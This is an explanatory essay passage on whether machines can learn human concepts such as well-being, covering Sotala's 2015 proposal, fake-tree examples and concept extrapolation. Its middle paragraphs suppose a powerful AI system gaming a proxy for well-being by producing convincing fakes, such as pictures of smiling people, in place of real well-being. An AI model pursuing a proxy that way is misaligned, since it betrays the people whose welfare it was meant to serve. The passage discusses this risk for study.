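Some of these disagreements are about words. Buckner and Boge could agree on everything a classifier does and still describe it differently. Other disagreements depend on facts researchers can find out, such as whether the assistant's inferences carry over to an invented animal.

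### Teaching machines what well-being is

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, note that people use evidence about what machines understand to support claims about safety. The connection is clearest for the concepts that describe what people value. In 2015 Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested how a machine might learn them. MIRI's *New paper* gives his reasoning in outline:

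1. Autonomous machines may need to act on concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define explicitly.
2. The human brain seems to form its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms.
3. A machine that used similar rules might form similar concepts.
4. So a machine might learn what well-being is without a definition.

Sotala listed serious obstacles. Human thought depends on having a body, evolution has shaped it, and people form concepts together with others. Someone would also have to compare the machine's concepts with human ones. In the online discussion *My new paper*, a reader compared the plan to teaching someone about the Moon by pointing at it instead of describing it, and Sotala agreed that this was basically what he meant. Räz's problem applies here, because most examples of people living well are also examples of people who smile and say they are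 satisfied, and a machine could learn to recognize the smiles or the statements instead.

A later argument from research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, holds that even a perfect imitation of how people apply a concept can miss what they are trying to pick out. Suppose a language model learns exactly how people decide whether to call something a tree. This helps it predict what they write, but a good enough fake can fool people, so a model that copies their procedure would call the fake a tree too. People are trying to pick out something closer to what they would call a tree after studying all the relevant biology. Training on text rewards a model much less for learning that, and such study may not even lead to a single answer. Asking the model for "real" trees doesn't help, because it would also interpret "real" by copying how people apply the word.

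Fake trees do little harm, but a powerful system that aimed at whatever people would label "well-being" might find it easier to produce convincing fakes, such as pictures of smiling people, than actual well-being. This is less worrying for weaker systems, since people's ordinary concepts may work well enough if nothing is searching hard for their flaws. A model can also learn that people stop calling something a tree when they find out it is plastic, because people write about the fakes they discover, but it cannot learn this from fakes that nobody has detected.

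Even without deception, it can be unclear how a concept applies in new circumstances. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes research on how an AI system should extend its concepts in such cases, for example when physicists replace the old theory of mass with special relativity, or when someone combines sausage and bread in a way no picture of a hot dog has shown. Under Boge's definition, a proxy for well-being could work in every task its developers tried and still fail in a situation they had not imagined.

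Having a concept in Butlin's sense would not prevent this. The man with the sore thigh has the concept of arthritis, but he would make a poor doctor. He has the concept because he is ready to accept correction, and that readiness would be valuable in a machine. The machine could defer to doctors about arthritis, but people do not agree on who the experts on well-being are.
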